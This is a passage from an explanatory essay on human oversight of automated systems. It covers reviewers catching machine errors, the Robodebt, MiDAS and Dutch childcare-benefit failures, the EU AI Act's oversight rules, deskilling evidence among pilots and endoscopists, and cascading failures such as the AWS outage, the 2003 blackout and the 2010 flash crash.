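The screening programme is also designed to tolerate mistaken objections. A radiologist who recalls a woman for more tests is usually wrong, like the reviewer with her 26 daily objections. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that 28% of the women recalled with AI had cancer, compared with 25% of those recalled without it. Even so, nobody tells radiologists to stop recalling women, because a recall leads to another test and everyone involved understands that missing a cancer is worse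 than an unnecessary recall. The clinic also learns from the further tests which suspicions were right.

The trial compared radiologists working with AI to radiologists working without it. No group used AI alone, so the results can't be used to work out how often the radiologists caught the AI's errors, or whether they made its results worse in some cases. The trial is strong evidence that a well-organised combination of AI and radiologists can do better than radiologists alone, which is what the hospitals needed to know, but it is weaker evidence that people can catch a machine's errors.

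### Three public programmes that went wrong

Governments have automated decisions under much worse conditions, and some of the most harmful systems used very simple rules. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began operating at scale in 2016, looked for welfare recipients who had been overpaid. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's data covered a whole year. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

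Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost the job and honestly reported no income while claiming benefits for the other six months. Averaging the earnings over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. Before Robodebt, officials treated such a mismatch as a reason to investigate, for example by asking the employer for payroll records. Robodebt largely removed that step and left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. Staff could correct the figures if someone supplied the payslips, but they had no control over the averaging.

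When the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement over the Robodebt scheme in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that income averaging was legally doubtful, and from March 2017 a member of the appeals tribunal, Terry Carney, repeatedly ruled that it could not by itself prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. It conceded only in November 2019, in a test case Victoria Legal Aid brought for Deanna Amato, a recipient, and announced refunds the following May. Better vigilance would not have helped much, because people inside the system had spotted the error years earlier but lacked the power to make anyone act on it.

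From October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud. The system compared claims with employers' records and, like Robodebt, could spread wages evenly over weeks in which the person had not worked. It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefits, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

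Robert Charette reported the results of the agency's later review in IEEE Spectrum in 2018. MiDAS had decided 40,195 fraud cases without any human involvement, and 85% of those findings were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589 cases, and 44% of those findings were wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but if they were roughly comparable, human involvement prevented many false accusations and failed to prevent many others. Claimants and a trade union sued in 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings later that year. Some victims waited until 2022 for a $20 million settlement.

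The Dutch childcare benefits affair involved a more complex system, and people played a larger part in it. From 2013 the tax authority used a model that learned from past cases to score the risk that a claim was incorrect, and it sent the highest-scoring claims to an official for review. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the official was not told why a claim had scored highly, so they could check the family's paperwork but not the reason for suspecting the family.

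The software chose many of the targets, but much of the damage came from how officials interpreted the law. They required parents to repay a whole year's benefit over a small unpaid contribution or a missing document, and the highest administrative court accepted that interpretation until October 2019. An early official estimate of about 26,000 affected parents later rose. The national ombudsman had criticised the authority's conduct in 2017, but parliament held an inquiry only after pressure from parents and their lawyer, journalists and a few of its own members. The government resigned after the inquiry, in January 2021.

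### Where the blame falls and what the law requires

When an automated system does harm, the person closest to it is easy to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, a human operator with little real control takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

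In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety operator was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board criticised the operator, but also found that Uber had done too little to guard against automation complacency and that the car's software had not correctly identified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable.

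In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, surveys 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, for the reasons that experiments on automation bias suggest. He also argues that the policies can make matters worse by legitimising the systems they were meant to restrain, because an agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the person who signs off its decisions.

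The Michigan figures are a reason not to dismiss human review as worthless. Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and present evidence that its form of oversight works, and the public could reject the plan before the system went into use. Robodebt would have been unlikely to pass, because testing income averaging on a few seasonal workers would have revealed the problem.

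The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit, policing and public benefits. Under Article 14, suppliers must design these systems so that an overseer can understand their abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

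Requiring reviewers to have authority would have addressed one of Robodebt's failures, and requiring competence matters because reviewers can lose their skill once they stop doing the work. But Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and Skitka's trained crews missed events even though they knew about automation bias. Margondai and colleagues recommend that organisations plant known errors among the system's outputs and count how many the reviewers find. The count would give regulators a number to enforce and reviewers the feedback that seemed to help the programmers.

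The Act's preamble also excludes from its definition of AI any software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so Robodebt's averaging would probably not count as AI, and Article 14 would not apply to it. The high-risk duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

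## What happens to human skills when machines take over the work

The AI Act requires organisations to give oversight to competent people, but people stay competent largely by doing the work themselves. When a machine takes over the work, they may lose their skills through lack of practice, which is called deskilling. The evidence for this is decent among pilots and mixed among doctors, and nobody has yet shown that the loss is permanent.

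### Bainbridge's argument and the evidence from pilots

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the operator to do the rest and to take over when the automation fails. These are the hardest parts of the job, and the operator now faces them without recent practice. At the waterworks, someone who used to adjust the chlorine many times a day would touch the controls only when something had already gone wrong.

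Bainbridge thought that both physical and mental skills would suffer. Operators who are out of practice overshoot and have to correct again, instead of making a few well-judged adjustments. Operators also recall what they know about a plant easily only if they use that knowledge often, and they gain it only by controlling the plant and seeing what happens. She observed that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills. She saw an irony in the fact that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because people so rarely have to take over from them.

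For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation the pilots could use. Most of the pilots still scanned their instruments and controlled the aircraft well by hand, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that the automation normally handled, such as tracking their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising instrument failures. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

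Margondai and colleagues treat this pattern, in which hand skills survive and diagnosis suffers, as the best-established template for deskilling. The pattern is a problem for human review, which consists almost entirely of diagnosis. But hand-flying can suffer too. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, were less precise than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. Neither team tested the same pilots before and after years of automation, so some of those who struggled may never have been good at the task.

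### Colonoscopy with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist inspects the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. Hospitals judge endoscopists partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates tend to get fewer cancers later. Researchers can use this rate to measure fairly directly how well doctors do when the AI is off.

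Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. They compared 1,443 procedures done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction, and found that the detection rate fell by about a fifth. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. They found no significant deskilling or improvement after the AI was removed. Okumura and colleagues tracked endoscopists at one centre for three years, across more than 4,700 matched procedures. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), these endoscopists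 did not get worse at working without AI.

| | Polish centres (Budzyń) | Norwegian clinics (Pedersen) | Single centre (Okumura) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted work | On AI-free days, while AI was in regular use | After the AI was gone | In AI-free procedures, while AI was in regular use |
| Endoscopists | 19, each with over 2,000 past procedures | 7 inexperienced, 6 experienced | Grouped by earlier detection rate |
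| Measure | At least one adenoma of any size | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | At least one adenoma of any size |
| Result without AI | 28.4% before, 22.4% after | Inexperienced: 31.9% before, 36.3% after. Experienced: 28.3% before, 27.2% after. Neither change significant | No decline, and faster learning among doctors who already detected many |

The Polish centres turned the AI on or off by date, following a schedule, and in the months after its arrival the doctors did 734 procedures with it and 648 without. The editorial wrongly describes the result as a decline after withdrawal, especially among less experienced doctors. The centres never withdrew the AI, and all 19 doctors were veterans. The mistake about withdrawal matters because a doctor who has AI on most days may look less hard on the days when it is off. Scientific American reports that Budzyń and colleagues suggested that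 continuous exposure to AI can leave clinicians less motivated and less focused. Pedersen and colleagues mention an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less while they used AI. They suggest that such an effect may disappear some time after the AI is removed, which would reconcile their result with the Polish one.

The Polish patients examined later were also slightly younger, which tends to lower detection, and more of them were men, which tends to raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which could affect detection substantially. The fall was larger in centres that had started with higher rates, according to The Hospitalist. Chance would produce some of that pattern,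 because a centre whose rate was unusually high by luck over three months will tend to have a lower rate afterwards.

Margondai and colleagues relay another objection, that the total number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly. This is weaker than it sounds because the total still fell by about 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43. That is nearly the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate, though the estimate is noisier. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed, which is more reassuring. But at about six per 100 procedures, they are too rare for a study of this size to rule out a modest change.

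Pedersen and colleagues' reassuring result also has gaps. They counted only polyps of at least 5 mm, so they would not have noticed if doctors had started to miss smaller adenomas. AI also helps a good deal in finding small adenomas. In a trial described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, it raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma of 5 mm or less from 26.5% to 33.7%. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The inexperienced ones were still learning, and their first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, long enough for ordinary improvement to hide a loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. Learning over time could also hide a loss in Okumura and colleagues' three-year study, and their team included developers of the AI.

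These results are somewhat more consistent with a modest slackening while AI is in use than with a lasting loss of skill. To settle the question, researchers would have to follow the same doctors during and after the period of AI use, with the same measure throughout.

### Learning a skill with AI help

The Polish endoscopists had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, so they had learned the skill before the machine arrived. Someone who starts the job afterwards may never acquire it, a problem that Ke and colleagues (2026) call "never-skilling" in medical education. An expert who is out of practice usually relearns faster than a beginner learns and may notice that something is wrong, whereas someone who never learned the skill may not know what is missing.

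*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. During four 90-minute mathematics sessions, some students practised with ordinary GPT-4, some with a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI. Practice scores were 48% higher with ordinary GPT-4 and 127% higher with the tutor than without AI. In a later exam without AI, students who had used ordinary GPT-4 scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Students who had used the tutor did about as well as those who had practised without AI, despite their much higher practice scores.

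Programmers learning on the job showed a similar gap. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 of them to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar Python library, and gave half of them an assistant based on GPT-4o. In a quiz straight afterwards, without AI, the assisted group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (about 15% of the marks, though the paper gives 17%). The assisted group had not completed the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, a skill that anyone supervising AI-written code needs. This was probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

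How people used the assistant seems to have affected their scores. Four people who had it do the whole task finished in about 20 minutes and scored 39%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Another four who repeatedly asked it to check or repair their code took 31 minutes and scored 24%. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own methods, stronger programmers may simply have asked better questions.

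*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments in which 1,222 people worked on fraction problems or reading questions. Some had an assistant based on GPT-5, which was removed without warning before the last three questions. In the first experiment, AI users solved 57% of those questions and the others solved 74%, but that gap is inflated because of how the researchers excluded participants. They dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the earlier problems or failed an attention check, which removed 26% of the people without AI but only 3% of the AI users, who could pass by copying answers. The second experiment screened everyone with a pretest before the AI appeared, and the gap was smaller, with AI users solving 71% and the others 77%. In the reading experiment, AI users answered 76% correctly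 and skipped 8%, while the others answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%.

People don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make working unaided feel like more effort, so people give up sooner. They tested people immediately and paid them the same whatever they scored, so the effect might not last until the next morning, or might never appear in a job where mistakes have consequences. Still, people can do worse without a machine because they try less, even if the skill is intact, and that may also be what happened in Poland.

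Frequent use of AI need not prevent learning. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment with 124 people, in which those who spent more of their time reasoning alone improved more. After accounting for this and for initial ability, the researchers found that the number of times people asked for help made no clear difference. Randomly assigned groups with cheap help, expensive help and no help ended up equally accurate, though the cheap-help group was slower. People's scores with AI also overstated how well they would do later without it, so an employer who judges trainees by their assisted work would probably overrate them.

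Research on older tools is somewhat reassuring. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. Hembree and Dessart (1986), the older review, covered calculators used alongside ordinary lessons, so the students still practised on paper. Even then, there was an exception in fourth grade, where sustained calculator use seemed to harm basic skills.

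### A model in which lost skill barely returns

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether a skill can disappear permanently. Park, Kim and Han tried to answer that with a mathematical model in *The enrichment paradox* (2026). They conclude that once AI is good enough, human skill collapses abruptly and, for practical purposes, does not recover.

The model follows two quantities that each run from 0 to 1. H is human skill and D is the share of work that people delegate. Skill changes over time according to

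dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first half of the right-hand side represents learning, which depends on the share of work people still do themselves, 1 − D, and on how much they already know. Learning slows as they approach full skill. The small number ε represents the teaching that lets a complete beginner start learning. The second half represents forgetting, which grows with the share of work people delegate. α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting.

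In the baseline settings, α is 0.05, β is 0.03 and ε is 0.01. With these values, someone with a skill of 0.8 who delegates a tenth of the work gains about 0.005 per time step. She loses about 0.008 if she delegates half, and breaks even at roughly a quarter.

Delegation changes according to

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

K is the ability of the AI. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others are delegating. The parameters γ and δ set the strength of these two effects. The two equations form a feedback loop, since delegating lowers skill, and lower skill makes the AI look better by comparison.

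When K is below 1, the model has two stable states. In one, people keep all their skill and delegate nothing, and in the other they delegate everything and have no skill left. A tipping line separates the two states, much as in Arthur's model of competing technologies, and the outcome depends on which side people start on.

The claimed threshold near K = 0.85 comes from a simulation of 100 workers with some random variation. In the equations themselves, the skilled state disappears only at K = 1. The simulated workers' average skill ends above 0.8 when K is below 0.80, at 0.59 when K is 0.85, and at 0.16 when K is 0.90. They start with a skill of about 0.8 and already delegate about a tenth of their work. When Park and colleagues ran the equations from a skill of 0.95 with 2% delegation, people kept nearly all their skill at every K below 1. The 0.85 figure therefore depends considerably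 on the starting point and the random variation. Park and colleagues call it a hypothesis, not an established fact.

The paper also estimates K from exam-style benchmarks, and by that estimate AI passed the threshold with GPT-4 in March 2023. The simulated time steps do not correspond to any real length of time, so it is hard to say whether a collapse is overdue.

Park and colleagues fitted the forgetting rate β to several published results, including the Polish one. If people delegate everything, D is 1, the learning half of the first equation vanishes, and skill decays exponentially: H(t) = H(0)e^(−βt). Park and colleagues chose a β of 0.02 a week to match the Polish fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a relative drop of 21%. At that rate, 12 weeks leave e^(−0.24), or 79%, of the original skill. One free parameter can always be set to match one data point exactly. If detection had fallen by only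 5%, a β of about 0.004 would have matched equally well. Park and colleagues acknowledge that such fits have no degrees of freedom.

The fit looks worse over longer periods. At 2% a week, the detection rate would drop from 28% to 10% within a year and to about 1% within three years, whereas Okumura and colleagues saw no decline over three years. The Polish doctors also did not delegate everything, since 47% of their procedures after the AI arrived were unassisted. With that share and the learning rate of 1 that Park and colleagues assume in their fits, the full equation has skill settling only 2% to 4% below its maximum.

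Some of the other fits don't measure forgetting. Bastani and colleagues' 17% is a gap between two groups of learners. For aviation, Park and colleagues treat a 38% failure rate on a pilot test as a 38% loss of skill. They also cite Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that pilots retain their motor skills, although according to that paper's subtitle, automation erodes them.

The model does better at matching 102 data points on mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. Scores could have changed for many other reasons, as Park and colleagues admit, and nearly the whole period came before chatbots.

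Their strongest claim is that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. They calculate that people starting from zero skill, with all AI gone, would need about 2,000 time units to reach half of full skill, but solving their equation gives about 92. The larger figure seems to come from applying the initial learning rate throughout, even though learning speeds up as people gain skill. Elsewhere in the paper, they report a recovery time of 78 units with the same ε. Under full delegation, people lose half their skill in about 23 units, so regaining half from nothing takes roughly four times as long as losing it, which is slow but hardly makes the loss irreversible.

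Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting loss after their clinics stopped using AI, which is encouraging but does not refute the model. In the model, too, a doctor who has lost a fifth of her skill recovers most of it if she goes back to doing all the work herself. The model's alarming claim is about people who have lost nearly all their skill, and Pedersen and colleagues did not study any. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), who built a different model of the same problem in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, call irreversible decline a modelling hypothesis and an open empirical question.

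The most useful part of Park and colleagues' model may be the parameter ε. When they raised it from 0.01 to 0.25, recovery took 28 time units instead of 78. For example, a waterworks that has lost its operators' skills can recover much sooner if someone nearby can still teach those skills. Park and colleagues conclude that institutions should protect training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships.

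### Practice without the machine

An obvious remedy is to require people to keep doing some of the work themselves. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator training where that was impractical. In Park and colleagues' simulation with K at 0.9, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raises their final skill from 0.16 to 0.31. The paper correctly describes this as preserving 92% more capability, but people still end up with less than a third of full skill.

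Aviation has the most developed rules for maintaining human skills. US airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, in the aircraft or an approved simulator. Since 2019, US airlines have also had to train them in simulators to fly by hand in difficult conditions, including a loss of reliable airspeed readings.

In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled an aircraft that could still fly. All 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the co-pilots had received no training in flying the aircraft manually at high altitude, so they may never have acquired the skill, rather than lost it.

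The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) mostly recommends manual flying on ordinary flights, as it did in safety alerts in 2013 and 2017. In 2016 the US transportation department's inspector general reported that the FAA could not determine how often airline pilots flew by hand.

Haslbeck and Hoermann's experiment with short-haul pilots suggests that practice maintains hand-flying skill. It is less clear whether the usual training maintains the ability to diagnose problems. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams gave airline pilots emergencies such as a stall or an engine failure in a simulator. The pilots responded well when an emergency unfolded as it did in their regular training, but much less consistently when it came as a surprise. Bainbridge had warned that trainers cannot simulate faults nobody has foreseen. An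 hour of hand-flying in good weather mainly exercises manual control, which Casner's pilots had kept, rather than diagnosis.

Medical rules tend to require a minimum volume of work without saying how doctors must do it. US radiologists who read mammograms must read at least 960 every two years, but they may use AI on all of them. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum for the safe use of AI, but it is not legally binding.

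AI-free days may not be enough. After the AI arrived, the Polish doctors still did nearly half of their procedures without it, more than twice the share in Park and colleagues' one-fifth rule. Their detection rate fell in those unassisted procedures. If the doctors were looking less hard, measuring their performance might help more than extra practice. Zhou's hospital, which does not use AI for colonoscopy, monitors each endoscopist's detection rate and withdrawal time and tries to help those with low detection rates. A hospital that uses AI could do the same, counting only unassisted procedures.

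Practising without AI on real patients can also harm them when the machine is better. Across 44 trials that Zhou cites, endoscopists found adenomas in 44.7% of procedures with AI and 36.7% without it, so on AI-free days some patients would go home with growths that doctors using AI would have found. Zhou's own hospital saw no benefit from AI in a three-month trial, and at such a hospital AI-free days would not harm patients. Elsewhere, endoscopists could practise on recorded examinations, much as pilots use simulators, but hospitals would still have to check that this improved their work on patients.

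## How failures spread through automated infrastructure

An endoscopist who misses more growths when the AI is off harms only her own patients. Faults in automated infrastructure can spread much further. Many services may share the faulty component, or a service that stops may take down others that depend on it. Automatic systems may also react to a fault, and to each other, before anyone understands what is happening. Real outages often involve more than one of these processes.

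### One component behind many services

A common-mode failure is one fault that disables many systems at once because they share a component. A spare doesn't protect against such a fault if it depends on the same component. Suppose a waterworks has two pumps, each out of action one day in 100. If they fail independently, the town loses both on one day in 10,000. If the same controller runs both and fails one day in 1,000, the town loses both about 11 times as often, and a third pump on that controller would hardly help.

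On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate about 8.5 million machines had crashed. They belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks that had little in common besides the software, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, in October 2025 began with a subtler fault. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the software that manages addresses for DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services rely. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its address in the internet's directory, the Domain Name System. One AWS program, the Planner, draws up lists of current addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the lists into effect, and they run independently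 in separate locations so that one can carry on if another fails. Late on 19 October, in northern Virginia, they interfered with each other:

1. One Enactor checked that its list was newer than the list in use, then ran into unusual delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer lists, and a second Enactor put one of them into effect.
3. The delayed Enactor, whose check was by now out of date, overwrote the new list with its old one.
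4. The second Enactor, clearing away old lists, deleted the one now in use. DynamoDB was left with no address in the region, and the inconsistent records stopped every Enactor from installing another list.

AWS had several Enactors as a protection against failure, and it took two of them to produce this one.

From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, new connections to DynamoDB in the region failed. Engineers found the cause within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but the disruption lasted almost 12 more hours. The system that manages AWS's physical servers must use DynamoDB to renew its hold on each server every few minutes. Once DynamoDB was back, the system had so many renewals to make that they expired before it could finish, and it kept requeuing them. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system, which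 recovered by 5:28 a.m.

The backlog then left new servers without working network connections. This caused automatic health checks to fail, which took even healthy equipment out of service until engineers turned off the automatic removals at 9:36 a.m.

Users lost access to Snapchat, the payment service Venmo, ChatGPT and Perplexity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025). Perplexity would have been a poor fallback for ChatGPT that night, even though different companies run them. An even less visible dependency affected Redshift, another AWS database. Its customers could not run queries with their usual credentials in any region of the world, because a defect made Redshift look up user groups in Virginia.

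### A power grid without its alarms

Electricity companies need computers and telephones to run the grid, and these in turn need electricity. In the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario, the computers failed first. The US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reconstructed the events in its final report of April 2004.

At 2:14 p.m. the alarm software stopped working at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio. The operators did not know, and took the lack of alarms to mean nothing was wrong. A neighbouring utility called at 2:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, but the operators had no alarm to confirm it. The regional coordinator might have warned them, but it could not use its own analysis software for most of the afternoon, partly because someone had forgotten to switch an automatic function back on.

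Between 3:05 and 3:41, three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected, though none was carrying more than its rated load. When a line disconnects, its electricity shifts to the remaining lines, so smaller lines became overloaded and started to fail too. Just before 4:06 a protective relay, which disconnects a line when it detects a fault, registered the overload on another major line as a short circuit and disconnected it. After that the failures spread too fast for anyone to intervene. By 4:13 more than 500 generating units had shut down.

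The Task Force concluded that the operators could have prevented the wider collapse by cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that last major line failed. This would have meant deliberately blacking out part of their own area, which no operator does when the grid seems healthy. They had more than an hour and a half between the loss of the alarms and the final cascade, but they lacked the information that it was time to act, which was Wiener's condition for using an off switch.

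Other services then failed because they had no power. Cleveland's water pumps stopped, and mobile phones lost service as the batteries at the masts ran down. Parts of the United States had no electricity for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

Investigators traced the alarm failure to a race condition, an error that appears only when two processes act in a particular order. The AWS outage 22 years later began with the same kind of error. These errors are hard to find by testing because the software works nearly every time.

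### A model of two networks that need each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) models how much damage two interdependent networks can absorb. The networks might represent power stations and the computers that control them. Random links join the nodes within each network, and every node also depends on one partner in the other network, which depends on it in turn. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network.

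Suppose a random set of power stations fails. The computers that depend on them fail too, and some other computers lose their connection to the main computer network. Those computers then stop working, and so do the power stations that depend on them. This may cut off more stations, and so on until nothing further fails.

Let *p* be the share of nodes that survive the initial damage, *a* the average number of links per node, and *P* the share still working at the end. For one network on its own,

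P = p(1 − e^(−aP))

The part in brackets is the chance that a node has at least one link to the main body. When two networks need each other, a node and its partner must both have such a link, so the bracket appears twice:

P = p(1 − e^(−aP))²

Solving these equations for an average of four links gives the following results.

| Nodes removed at the start | Still working, one network | Still working, each of two dependent networks |
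|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93% | 90% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

A single network breaks up when *p*, the fraction of nodes left after the initial failure, falls to 1/*a*, where *a* is the average number of links per node. With four links per node, that means removing 75% of the nodes. Two networks that depend on each other collapse when *p* falls below 2.4554/*a*, or after the loss of about 39%. A single network shrinks gradually to nothing, but the dependent pair goes from more than 30% working to none with hardly any extra damage, so an operator who judged the danger by how much was still running would get very little warning.

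A single network with a few highly connected hubs tolerates random damage well. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that when two networks depend on each other, hubs make them more fragile than networks whose nodes all have similar numbers of links, because a hub in one network may rely on a poorly connected node in the other.

The model leaves out most of what engineers would want to know about a real grid, including batteries, repairs, distances and operators, and it assumes that every node depends completely on exactly one partner. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) extends the model to networks in which only some nodes depend on the other network. If few enough do, the collapse becomes gradual again instead of abrupt, which is an argument for giving at least some power stations and control centres their own fallback.

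More seriously, the model leaves out load. Removing 5% of its nodes does little harm, yet the 2003 blackout grew from the loss of a few power lines, because each loss pushed more electricity onto the remaining lines. The model therefore explains why a badly damaged system might collapse suddenly, but not how a small fault leads to widespread failure.

It also ignores the reason for connecting the networks. Korkali and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, modelled a power grid whose operators use communications to limit a cascade while it is happening. In all but the most extreme version of the model, closer connection made the grid less vulnerable. The 39% threshold therefore applies to an idealised pair of networks and is not an estimate for the American grid.

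### Trading faster than people can follow

On 6 May 2010, automated trading sent US share prices down and most of the way back up in under half an hour. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission described this "flash crash" in a joint report that September. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual-fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set its program to target 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes, though an earlier sale of that size had taken the company more than five hours.

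High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on, often to each other. The selling program responded to the extra volume by selling faster. Suppose ordinary investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, so the program sells 900. If fast traders pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 50,000, the program sells 4,500, even though no new investor wants to buy. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

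At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. Individual shares were already affected, because many firms' systems had paused or cut back their trading when prices moved abnormally. With few real offers left, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices over 60% away from those a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000 a share. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. By about 3:00 most shares were back near their earlier prices.

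The mutual fund's share of the blame is still disputed. Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large orders he meant to cancel, pleaded guilty in 2016 to charges that covered his trading that day. But the five-second pause is strong evidence that the interaction between programs mattered, because little else can have changed in five seconds.

From June 2010, US exchanges halted trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. Regulators later replaced this rule with moving price limits. They also lowered the threshold for halting the whole market, so a 7% fall in the S&P 500 now normally stops trading for 15 minutes, as it did four times in March 2020. Halts can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, and traders struggled to price funds whose underlying shares they could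 not trade.

Pausing a market for five seconds does almost no harm, but a power grid cannot pause because supply has to match demand at every moment. Two opposing armies have no authority like an exchange that could make them both pause.

### The failures of November 2026

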